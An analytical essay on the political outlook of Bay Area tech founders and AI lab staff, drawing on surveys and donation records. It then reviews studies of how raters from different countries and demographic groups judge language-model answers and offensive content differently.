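Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed technology founders and chief executives about their values. They drew names at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and their leaders, and tried to survey 4,245 people in the last week of February 2017. They got 691 responses (16%) and dropped 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most respondents were millionaires, and the median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital.

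The researchers asked 1,152 political party donors and 1,636 members of the public the same questions. Only around 72 people in the public sample (about 4.4%) said they were millionaires, so the comparisons with wealthy Americans in general are rough.

The survey covered technology founders across the United States, only some of whom lived in the Bay Area. But Broockman and colleagues found the same differences when they compared people within the same geographic areas, which suggests that the founders' outlook is tied more to their occupation than to where they live.

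The founders were overwhelmingly Democratic. In the 2016 election, 75.2% supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8% Donald Trump. On social issues they were about as liberal as Democratic donors and clearly more liberal than ordinary Democrats. Nearly all (96%) supported same-sex marriage, when Gallup put national support at 64%. Most also favoured gun control (82%), treated abortion as a matter of personal choice (79%) and opposed the death penalty (67%).

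They also supported taxing people like themselves. Some 83% favoured higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. They were more internationalist on trade and immigration than any other group except Democratic donors, with 87% saying free trade agreements were a good thing and 56% wanting more immigration. When asked about a conflict between living standards overseas and American jobs, 44% put living standards overseas first, a position more than 80% of ordinary Democrats rejected, according to Broockman and Malhotra's summary for Good Authority, *America’s tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (2017).

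The founders' views described so far resemble those of Democratic donors, but their views on the labour market differ. Among the founders, 82% said it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier, compared with about 30% of ordinary Democrats. And 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats and 18% of Democratic donors. Broockman and colleagues averaged the answers in each policy area into a score from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal). On regulation, the founders scored 0.15 lower than Republican voters and within 0.05 of Republican donors.

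One question asked people to choose between four combinations of economic policy:

| | Regulate tightly, redistribute | Don't regulate tightly, redistribute | Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
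| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

The founders were the only one of these groups in which most people wanted to let markets operate freely and then tax those who gain the most. About a third of ordinary voters in each party held the same view. In Gelfand (2020), *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’*, an interview with Broockman and Malhotra, Malhotra says that some people call this outlook "liberaltarian".

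The label is a little misleading, because few founders were libertarians. The survey asked whether people would like to live in a society where the government provides only national defence and police protection, and leaves people alone to earn what they can. In 2017, only 23.5% of the founders agreed, compared with 43.8% of Democrats and 62.5% of Republicans in the public. Famous Silicon Valley libertarians, such as the investor Peter Thiel, held a minority view among founders.

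### Principle or self-interest?

Founders might oppose regulation because it costs them money. Broockman and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly dividing each sample in two. One half read about surge pricing, in which Uber raises fares when demand is high. The other half read about florists who raise prices when a holiday increases demand. If founders were only defending their own industry, they should have judged the florists more harshly than Uber.

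Among technology founders, 93% thought Uber's higher fares were fair, and 96% thought florists' higher prices were. Among the public, 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's fares were fair, while 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the florists' prices were unfair. This is good evidence that founders support market pricing on principle, because software founders gain nothing from higher flower prices. Similarly, about as many founders wanted to weaken public-sector unions (72%) as private-sector ones (76%), though public-sector unions affect their businesses much less.

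The evidence that founders are generally hostile to regulation is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On a four-point scale of agreement that government regulation of business does more harm than good, founders averaged 2.61, almost the same as ordinary Democrats (2.58), while Democratic donors averaged 1.67. Another part of the sample was asked about regulation of the financial industry instead. Founders averaged 2.11 and ordinary Democrats 2.38, so founders were more favorable to regulating that industry.

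Another set of questions asked whether regulation of particular industries should increase, stay the same or decrease. Answers were scored from 0 for an increase to 1 for a decrease, so an average below 0.5 means more people wanted an increase than a decrease. The founders averaged about 0.28 for finance, health insurance and oil and gas, and about 0.35 for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. Democrats and Democratic donors favored regulation more, at about 0.20 and 0.25, so the paper's comparison holds. But "opposed to regulation" describes the founders poorly, because on balance they wanted more of it in both groups of industries. They objected most strongly to rules about hiring, firing, unions and gig work.

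Broockman and colleagues argue that people with certain values tend to go into technology and do well there. They measured one of these values, authoritarianism, with questions about raising children that political scientists have long used, such as whether it is more important for a child to have independence or respect for elders, and obedience or self-reliance. The founders scored very low on authoritarianism. Many of them would presumably tell the parent of the sixteen-year-old who no longer wants to go to church to let her decide, but so would many teachers and social workers.

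In March 2018, the researchers also surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Both computer science and biology majors were more liberal than college-educated Democrats on redistribution, social issues and globalisation. But 57% of the computer science students chose light regulation with redistribution, almost the same share as the founders, compared with 39% of the biology students. The computer science students also matched the founders on whether Uber and the florists were being fair.

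This suggests that much of the outlook exists before anyone has a company to protect, though it isn't proof, since computer science students may look forward to owning one. Broockman and colleagues reply that future self-interest would not explain why the students want to tax the wealthy or side with florists. The students did differ from founders on unions, where their views resembled those of other Democrats. If founders learn to dislike unions by running companies, a young engineer at an AI laboratory may not share that view.

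Greg Ferenstein, the journalist among the three, thinks a deeper belief connects these views. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics*, he calls it "a radical optimism in the future". He argues that founders accept disruption to jobs, borders and schools because they expect growth and new technology to leave almost everyone better off. The survey offers some support, since 80% of founders would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but slowed growth. The rest of his evidence comes from conversations with dozens of founders, including Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, and from examples he chose. Optimism is a plausible explanation, but the survey did not measure it the way it measured views on unions.

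The researchers collected all of these answers in the month after Trump's first inauguration in January 2017, when OpenAI was just over a year old and Anthropic did not yet exist. The respondents had led companies in 2013, and founders whose companies had since closed were less likely to reply.

### Technology workers, and the leaders who moved right

Ordinary technology workers have long given more to Democrats than to Republicans. Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, analysed donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta for the 2022 midterms and found that 15% went to Republican candidates or committees, a larger share than in either of the two previous elections. These employees were still strongly Democratic, at least among those who donated.

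Some of their bosses moved much further after 2024. Silicon Valley's big donors had already split by September 2024, when Fortune (2024) listed Hoffman as well as Musk, Thiel and the investor David Sacks among them, and described several prominent cryptocurrency investors as leaning conservative. The AI industry began spending heavily on Trump's incoming administration after he won, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reports that Sam Altman once compared Trump to Hitler and gave $200,000 to Joe Biden's 2024 campaign. After Trump announced the Stargate AI venture, Altman wrote that watching him more carefully had "really changed my perspective".

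OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than Altman. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that he and his wife Anna gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports AI-friendly candidates, and MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Fortune (2025) says Leading the Future is willing to back both Democrats and Republicans and shares Sacks's opposition to burdensome regulation. Sacks was by then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

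A founder with typical 2017 views could have made this move without changing his mind about anything. He would already have wanted lighter rules for business. Once a Republican administration offered them for AI, he only had to decide that this mattered more to him than immigration, trade or abortion. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, offers the less flattering explanation that companies were buying influence with a president who takes a transactional approach to government. Either explanation would leave the leaders' social views much as they were. Donation records can't settle the matter because they don't include donors' reasons for giving.

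### Staff of the AI laboratories

The people who work on the models appear to differ from both groups, at least on AI. Many belong to, or have friends in, two overlapping communities that are strong in the Bay Area. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists, whose community centers on the website LessWrong, try to reason more accurately, and began worrying about advanced AI long before most people had heard of it. Many people in both communities think AI might cause a catastrophe, and quite a few went to work at AI companies for that reason.

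Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* suggests that effective altruism partly explains why staff at these companies donate so much to politics. Transformer is itself connected to effective altruism through its main donor, Coefficient Giving, whose employees have also donated to some of the candidates these staff support. By the end of March 2026, federal records listed 302 donations from Anthropic employees, totaling more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, totaling more than $300,000. Much of the money from Anthropic employees went to two Democrats who had written state laws on AI safety, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California.

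Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its employees all gave to Public First, a bipartisan committee that favours AI regulation. Amodei gave $1 million, and Mission Local found that the employees had together given another $2.2 million. The company gave $40 million to the related Public First Action, according to a Transformer tracker.

Some OpenAI employees opposed their president, Brockman, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future, which Brockman helped fund, spent millions against Bores. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000, and one gave $200,000 to another committee that supported him. Seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a committee founded partly to counter Brockman's network, according to *Wired* reporting relayed in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Bores lost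 in June to Micah Lasher, who told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. The two camps had spent $27 million on the race, according to Fortune (2026).

The dispute continued inside OpenAI. The company says it has given nothing to super PACs and that employees who donate speak for themselves. At the start of October 2026, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the change to pressure from staff.

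These records show that OpenAI's employees do not all share one view, so the phrase "OpenAI's values" is misleading if it suggests they do. The records are a much worse guide to what the typical employee thinks, because few people donated and a handful of them gave most of the money. Anthropic's donors gave an average of just over $12,500 each, which implies that there were only about 70 of them. Google DeepMind's staff gave at least $320,000, of which $250,000 came from one engineer. Mission Local traced $205,000 of the Guardrails Alliance money to two OpenAI employees; if they are among *Wired*'s seven, the other five gave roughly $10,000 between them.

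The sample also excludes foreign citizens without permanent residence, who cannot legally donate to American campaigns. AI laboratories hire many of them. Federal filings omit people whose donations total less than $200. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University who studies corporate political activity, told Mission Local that "we're looking at a subset of workers that have strong political opinions" and added that they presumably also have job security. An engineer who votes Republican, or who thinks her colleagues worry too much about AI, has less reason to appear in the records.

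Even for the donors, the gifts are mostly evidence of their views on AI law. Bores and Wiener are Democrats, but they ran in places where Democrats mostly compete with other Democrats, and Public First supports candidates of both parties. A donor might support Bores for his AI bill but disagree with him about policing or schools. The filings don't show what an Anthropic researcher thinks about religion, marriage or parental authority, the subjects on which Vance's supporters are most likely to find an assistant's answers offensive.

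The donations contradict one expectation from the 2017 survey, which found founders unusually wary of regulation. In 2026, a visible group of AI employees, many of them highly paid and with a financial interest in their companies, spent heavily to get more regulation of their own industry.

### What AI experts and the public think of AI

Americans in general are less hopeful about AI than the people who build or study it. In April 2025, Pew published a comparison of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it found through lists of authors and presenters at AI conferences. Over the next 20 years, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of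 the experts.

These gaps are larger than most of those between founders and ordinary Democrats in the 2017 survey. But similar shares of the public (58%) and the experts (56%) worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Many of the experts were academics, and Pew did not select them for living near San Francisco. Their answers are therefore a reasonable guide to the profession's optimism but a poorer guide to the opinions of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

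In a more recent Gallup poll, cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. This is a different attitude from the one Pew measured, since people can like ChatGPT and still not want a data centre nearby. But the poll shows that many Americans consider drawbacks that an enthusiast might treat as minor.

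Experts who fear AI can differ from the public as much as enthusiasts do. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon, told Mission Local that most people were "reasonably preoccupied with putting food on the table and making car payments". He thought they should worry more about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers. A laboratory could therefore employ both optimists and pessimists and still be full of people who, unlike most Americans, think AI is the most important subject in the world.

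### Is Vance right about the people?

Vance's claim that AI developers are extremely secular is plausible but largely untested. Residents of the San Francisco area are less religious than other Americans, and liberals everywhere are less religious than conservatives, so a San Francisco laboratory probably has few regular churchgoers. This has to be inferred from the developers' neighbours and political allies because neither Broockman and colleagues' policy scales nor donation records cover religion.

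Vance's other label, "extremely progressive", fits the founders of 2017 on same-sex marriage, abortion and immigration, where they were to the left of most Democrats, but not on unions or firing workers, where most Democrats would have called them conservative. Vance made an exception for Musk, but he should also have made one for Brockman, who helped found OpenAI and has given millions to a committee that supports Trump. The label is probably more accurate for rank-and-file staff, judging by technology workers' past donations, but nobody has published a survey of laboratory employees that would confirm this.

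### How to recognise a technologist's outlook

Suppose an assistant supports same-sex marriage, wants higher taxes on millionaires and thinks the sixteen-year-old should decide for herself about church. Those answers would be compatible with Bay Area influence, but also with the influence of academics, journalists or Democratic donors in general. To tell these apart, one has to ask about things on which technologists disagree with other liberals. The 2017 survey suggests several:

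| | Technology entrepreneurs | Democrats in the public |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions should have less influence | 74% | 33% |
| Government should make it easier to fire workers | 82% | about 30% |
| Uber's surge pricing is fair | 93% | 43% |
| Florists may fairly raise prices on a holiday | 96% | 39% |
| Redistribute, but don't regulate business tightly | 60% | 36% |

An assistant that expressed the usual liberal positions along with those in the left-hand column would have views like a technology founder's. If it instead combined those liberal positions with support for unions, employment protection and price controls, its views would be more like a Democratic donor's, and it would be hard to argue that it encoded the values of Bay Area technologists in particular.

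Optimism about technology also belongs on the list, with some caution. Predicting that AI will improve people's jobs would put an assistant closer to Pew's experts than to the public. But that optimism might be advertising rather than a shared outlook, since the company that trains the assistant also sells AI. Questions about older technologies, such as nuclear power or genetically modified crops, would reduce this problem. Views on regulating AI are a poor test, since Brockman and his own employees disagree about it.

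Market pricing is a weak test for a different reason, because base models are trained on many economics textbooks that explain why prices should rise with demand. An assistant could therefore side with the florists without any influence from founders, raters or anyone else in California. Its answers on unions and firing would be better evidence of that influence, especially if the base model answered differently before post-training.

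## Do raters from different regions and cultures judge answers differently?

Hiring different raters changes an assistant only if the new raters prefer different answers. The best evidence on this comes from researchers who gave similar tasks to people in many places and recorded each person's choices.

### Free conversations with 21 models

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In late 2023 the participants talked with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on topics that reflected their values, two on topics that were controversial where they lived, and two on anything. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to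 "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. Kirk and colleagues didn't tell participants what makes a good answer, so the 8,011 conversations should be closer to people's own preferences than the data that OpenAI or DeepMind collected.

The researchers ranked the models using everyone's ratings, then again using only some participants' ratings. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when they counted only Americans' ratings. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B, from a French company, rose seven among those in Africa. The rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did very well on controversial subjects but not in the unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

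Some of this movement is probably noise. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models became hard to separate. The American and British samples had about 300 people each, which left roughly 900 for all other countries. Participants from different regions were also partly rating answers to different questions. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people anywhere else. Kirk and colleagues found some near-identical prompts from different people, including a cluster asking whether God exists, with seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Preferences still differed when the question was the same, but fourteen people are too few to show whether religion was the reason.

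Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. Groups of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited the American sample less well than the models picked by representative groups of 100 Americans. Groups of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the whole sample slightly better than the representative groups' picks did, but suited its non-White members less well. Even the most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

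PRISM's participants were more Western, White and educated than the world's population, and the models were told to keep their answers to 50 words. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger but geographically narrower study, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two of 28 models at once and choose between them. The three researchers work for Prolific, which makes its money recruiting participants, so they have an interest in showing that it matters who takes part. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or over.

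When participants compared two models on "trust, ethics and safety", they declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that these qualities don't come up reliably in ordinary chats, and more than 70% of the conversations were requests for information. A developer could therefore recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, let them chat about health and sport, and learn very little about where their values differ.

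### When every answer has the same outlook

Raters can also only choose from the answers in front of them. Suppose someone types "I'm struggling with a loss". A devout rater might prefer an answer that mentions the comfort of faith, and a secular rater one that doesn't. Write each rater's score for an answer as

score = s + w × f

where s covers warmth, clarity and so on, f is 1 if the answer mentions faith and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how much the rater likes that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

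score(A) − score(B) = (s_A − s_B) + w × (f_A − f_B)

If neither answer mentions faith, the last term is zero for any w. The devout rater and the secular rater will both pick the warmer answer, so they will agree in the preference data.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four answers to each. One answer was a Llama model's default response. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared the other three to differ on one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values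 to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices varied widely around a balanced middle, and a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, and nearly all of the English answers were secular and self-expressive. When a model generated four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and an answer expressing survival values only 30% of the time.

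Zhang and colleagues calculate that the models matched 41% of people's preferences. They counted everyone who scored at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest-scoring model. Many of the other 59% probably had middling scores rather than traditional ones. GPT-4o scored the models' answers, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. The 41% is therefore approximate, but these limitations can't explain why 21 models from different developers all scored as secular and self-expressive.

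An experiment showed how much this limits training. Researchers had GPT-4o play a rater who always preferred, say, the more traditional answer to prompts from PRISM, then trained Llama models on its choices. When the candidates were PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the trained models barely moved towards the rater's values. When a single model had been told to write four candidates representing "diverse values", the trained models beat the original Llama models about 70% to 90% of the time. PRISM's participants may therefore have differed from each other more than their ratings could show.

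Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people split over the same answers.

### Americans, Germans and the models tuned on their ratings

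In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated the answers to five prompts on five scales, for 27,375 ratings in all. Every prompt was about gender, and the answers came from a version of the Vicuna model without safety training, so raters saw more objectionable material than ChatGPT would normally give them.

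The paper, published in 2026, reports these differences:

| Group | Compared with | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
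| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower |

The differences between groups are smaller than the percentages suggest. The percentages come from a regression for ranked categories, which normally gives changes in odds. If they are read that way, when half of the White raters agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 59% of Black raters would. If half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would.

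Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in how toxic, stereotyped or helpful they rated the answers, even though all of the prompts concerned gender. Ali and colleagues also included country in the regression but report no gap between Americans and Germans. Members of the same group disagreed a good deal with each other. On toxicity, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each political, ethnic and gender group, far below the 0.85 that the five researchers reached when they sorted Anthropic's data by value.

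The researchers then split the ratings by group and fine-tuned seven open models on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini scored their responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberals scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives, and models trained on ratings from White raters scored 0.046 higher than those trained on ratings from Black raters. All three differences were statistically significant. Training on one quality did not noticeably affect the other.

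These effects are small compared with the effect of the training itself. Tuning on all raters' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Reducing the five-point scale to yes or no shrank that improvement by 0.044, so the choice of scale mattered slightly more than the raters' gender. The method of combining conflicting ratings mattered more than either.

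Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet oddly, the models trained on their ratings seemed to have less of it. Perhaps raters who are easily satisfied give a model less to improve on. The result may also reflect how emotional awareness was measured, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a model could meet Black raters' standard very well and still score lower by those experts' standard. The experiment is good evidence that a group's ratings affect the model trained on them, but poor evidence that one group's ratings produce a better model than another's.

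Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on American and German ratings. Both countries are rich and Western in any case. Conservatives and older people were underrepresented among the raters.

### Safety and offence across countries

Developers also need people to judge whether an answer is safe. If only one person rates each answer, developers can't tell whether an unusual rating is due to the answer or the rater. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo et al., 2023) therefore collects ratings of each chatbot conversation from many people whose age, gender and ethnicity are known. Its larger version has 990 conversations and 119 raters from the United States and India, with about 52 raters per conversation.

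In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues at Google (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of social media comments from 0 to 4. The comments were in English and participants had to be fluent in it, which makes the sample less typical of Egypt or Vietnam than of Australia. An earlier paper on the same data, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), gives the regional averages. Participants from Arab countries gave the highest ratings, averaging 1.19, and those from Latin America averaged 1.13. Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and several neighbouring countries) were lowest, at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and social status.

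Countries differed more than regions did. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2 and China below 0.6. But over two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, and Davani and colleagues warn that the makeup of that pool may partly explain the Chinese result.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed DICES, D3CODE, PRISM and five other datasets with a single method. They had gone through 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. In simplified form, their model is

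rating = average + strictness of the rater + severity of the item + noise

Some raters are stricter than others about everything. Saakyan and colleagues asked how much of the variation in strictness goes away once the model knows a rater's demographics (age, gender and usually ethnicity), or the cultural zone of the rater's country:

| Dataset | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
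|---|---|---|
| DICES (larger version) | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Average of all eight | 5.3% | 5.1% |

In six of the eight datasets, adding cultural zone to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions. Culture therefore explains some differences in strictness that age and ethnicity do not, but most of the differences remain unexplained even when the model includes both culture and demographics.

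Saakyan and colleagues also counted how often leaving out a culture's raters would change the verdict on an item. They sorted countries into four groups by which side of each of Inglehart and Welzel's two scales they fall on, then looked for items that most raters in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. In most of the datasets, around 10% of items met this test. In DICES, 130 of 990 conversations did. Of these, 107 were unsafe only to the Indian raters, who made up the traditional, survival-minded group, so a company that relied on Americans alone would have passed them. The other 23 were unsafe only to the Americans.

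The 10% figure is a loose estimate. A group needed only three ratings to count, so some items must have qualified by chance, and a stricter threshold brings the figure down to about 3%. Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict each group's verdicts. On D3CODE, none consistently did better than labelling everything unsafe. The models were small, such as GPT-5 Nano, but the result gives developers reason to doubt that AI feedback can replace raters they haven't hired.

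### Raters within the United States

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless messages in African American English, and five contained swearing. More conservative participants rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Politics accounts for about 14% of the variation in how offensive participants found those posts (the square of −0.37).

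Beliefs about race predicted the ratings better than politics did. Raters who scored higher on a scale measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities gave lower offensiveness ratings. The correlation was −0.51, which accounts for about 26% of the variation. The rater's own race mattered less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and White participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

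Conservatives were more lenient on some posts, but they rated the posts in African American English as more toxic than liberals did, and people with traditional values objected more to the swearing. A company that added conservatives to its rater pool would therefore get fewer objections of some kinds and more of others.

These correlations are high partly because of the study's design. Sap and colleagues chose posts likely to divide people and averaged each person's ratings over several of them, which removes much of the noise. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, and only beliefs about race, hate speech and free speech, not politics, predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts.

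Other American studies conflict on age. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters considered the same Reddit comments more offensive than other raters did, and that people over 60 took more offence than the middle-aged. Ratings did not differ between men and women or by level of education. But in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were among those more likely to call a random comment toxic. The age results may differ because the second study also used comments from Twitter and 4chan.

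No published study seems to compare raters from different parts of the United States directly. YouGov matched Zhang and colleagues' American sample to the population by region, but the main results are for the country as a whole. A national sample would not help much with San Francisco, because the metro area has a little over 1% of the country's people and a survey of 3,000 Americans would include about 40 people from there. Recruiting in Alabama would presumably bring in more conservatives and churchgoers, and Sap and colleagues' results suggest that this could change ratings of posts about race. It is unknown whether an Alabamian and a Californian with the same politics and religion would rate answers differently.

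### Most of the variation is within groups

Two groups can differ reliably on average although most of their members overlap. The largest gap between regions in Davani and colleagues' data is an example. Raters from Arab countries averaged 1.19 and those from Oceania 0.80, a gap of 0.39, but the standard deviations of the ratings were 1.48 and 1.19. If both regions supplied the same number of ratings, then

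variance between regions = (0.39 / 2)² ≈ 0.04

variance within regions = (1.48² + 1.19²) / 2 ≈ 1.80

Region would account for only about 2% of the total variation, even for the two regions furthest apart. Part of the variation within a region arises because some comments are worse than others, but Davani and colleagues separated this out. Across the whole dataset, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Individual differences thus accounted for about eleven times as much of the variance as country and region together.

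The participants' moral values explain a little of this. Someone who scored a point above their country's average on concern about harm to others rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. A country's average level of this concern had no significant effect.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained Llama 3 to predict the ratings that 2,614 people gave in five datasets, including the smaller version of DICES. Telling the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions slightly. Giving it an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, demographics didn't help. The slight improvement came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, because their demographics were enough to identify them.

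This is strong evidence against assuming that a 40-year-old Black woman with a degree will rate like others who fit that description. It is less relevant to Vance's complaint, because Orlikowski and colleagues did not test politics, religion or country.

Group membership can change which answer wins even when it explains little of the variance in raters' choices. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 55% of one and 45% of the other prefer answer A to answer B. The variance between the groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the total variance is 0.25, so membership explains 1% of it. Knowing a rater's group would let someone guess the rater's choice correctly only 55% of the time. But if the developer records the majority preference, the result is A when the raters come from the first group and B when they come from the second. So critics who say it matters who the raters are and researchers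 who say demographics predict very little can both be right, at least where opinion is nearly even.

### The question, the instructions and the rater's care

What raters are asked to think about can affect their judgments more than their backgrounds do. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), people with lived experience relevant to the content felt it was closer to their own lives than people without that experience did, but the two groups did not differ in how harmful they rated it. Asking raters to draw on their own experience raised harm ratings by 0.40 points among those without the relevant experience and by 0.28 among those with it.

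Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half use their own. Judgments differed somewhat less between regions when participants had the definition, but the differences were still significant.

*Who and What?* (2026) finds that only two of the rater characteristics it considers predicted toxicity ratings consistently in all three splits of the data: whether raters were fine with seeing the post, and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are so close to the toxicity rating itself that they hardly explain it, but the result suggests that a rater's reaction to a particular post predicts toxicity ratings better than demographics or general moral outlook.

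Careless rating is the hardest of these influences to measure because it can look like honest disagreement. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer A, but a fifth of each group clicks at random. The recorded shares will be 58% and 42%, so carelessness shrinks the measured difference from 20 points to 16. It can also create a false difference if it is more common in one country's pool than in another's. Most of these researchers took precautions. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who failed even one of five easy checks, and Petrova and colleagues removed under 1.6% of their participants for low effort. How much careless rating remained is unknown, so it is plausible but unproven that carelessness matters more than culture.

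### Which subjects divide raters

The widest gaps concern religion, race, gender and sexuality. In D3CODE, the regions' majority verdicts differed most on comments that mentioned a social group, such as Christians, Muslims, or gay or transgender people. The average standard deviation between regions was 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for comments the researchers chose because earlier raters had disagreed about them. Saakyan and colleagues describe a comment that began by calling something about the Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from traditional but self-expressive countries objected to it, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

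Regions sometimes agree in unexpected ways. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a comment blaming feminism for transgender athletes offensive, while most in Western Europe, India, the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa did not. Americans and Egyptians may have had different reasons, with one group objecting to the comment's hostility and the other to its subject, but a model trained on their ratings would learn only that raters in both regions found it offensive.

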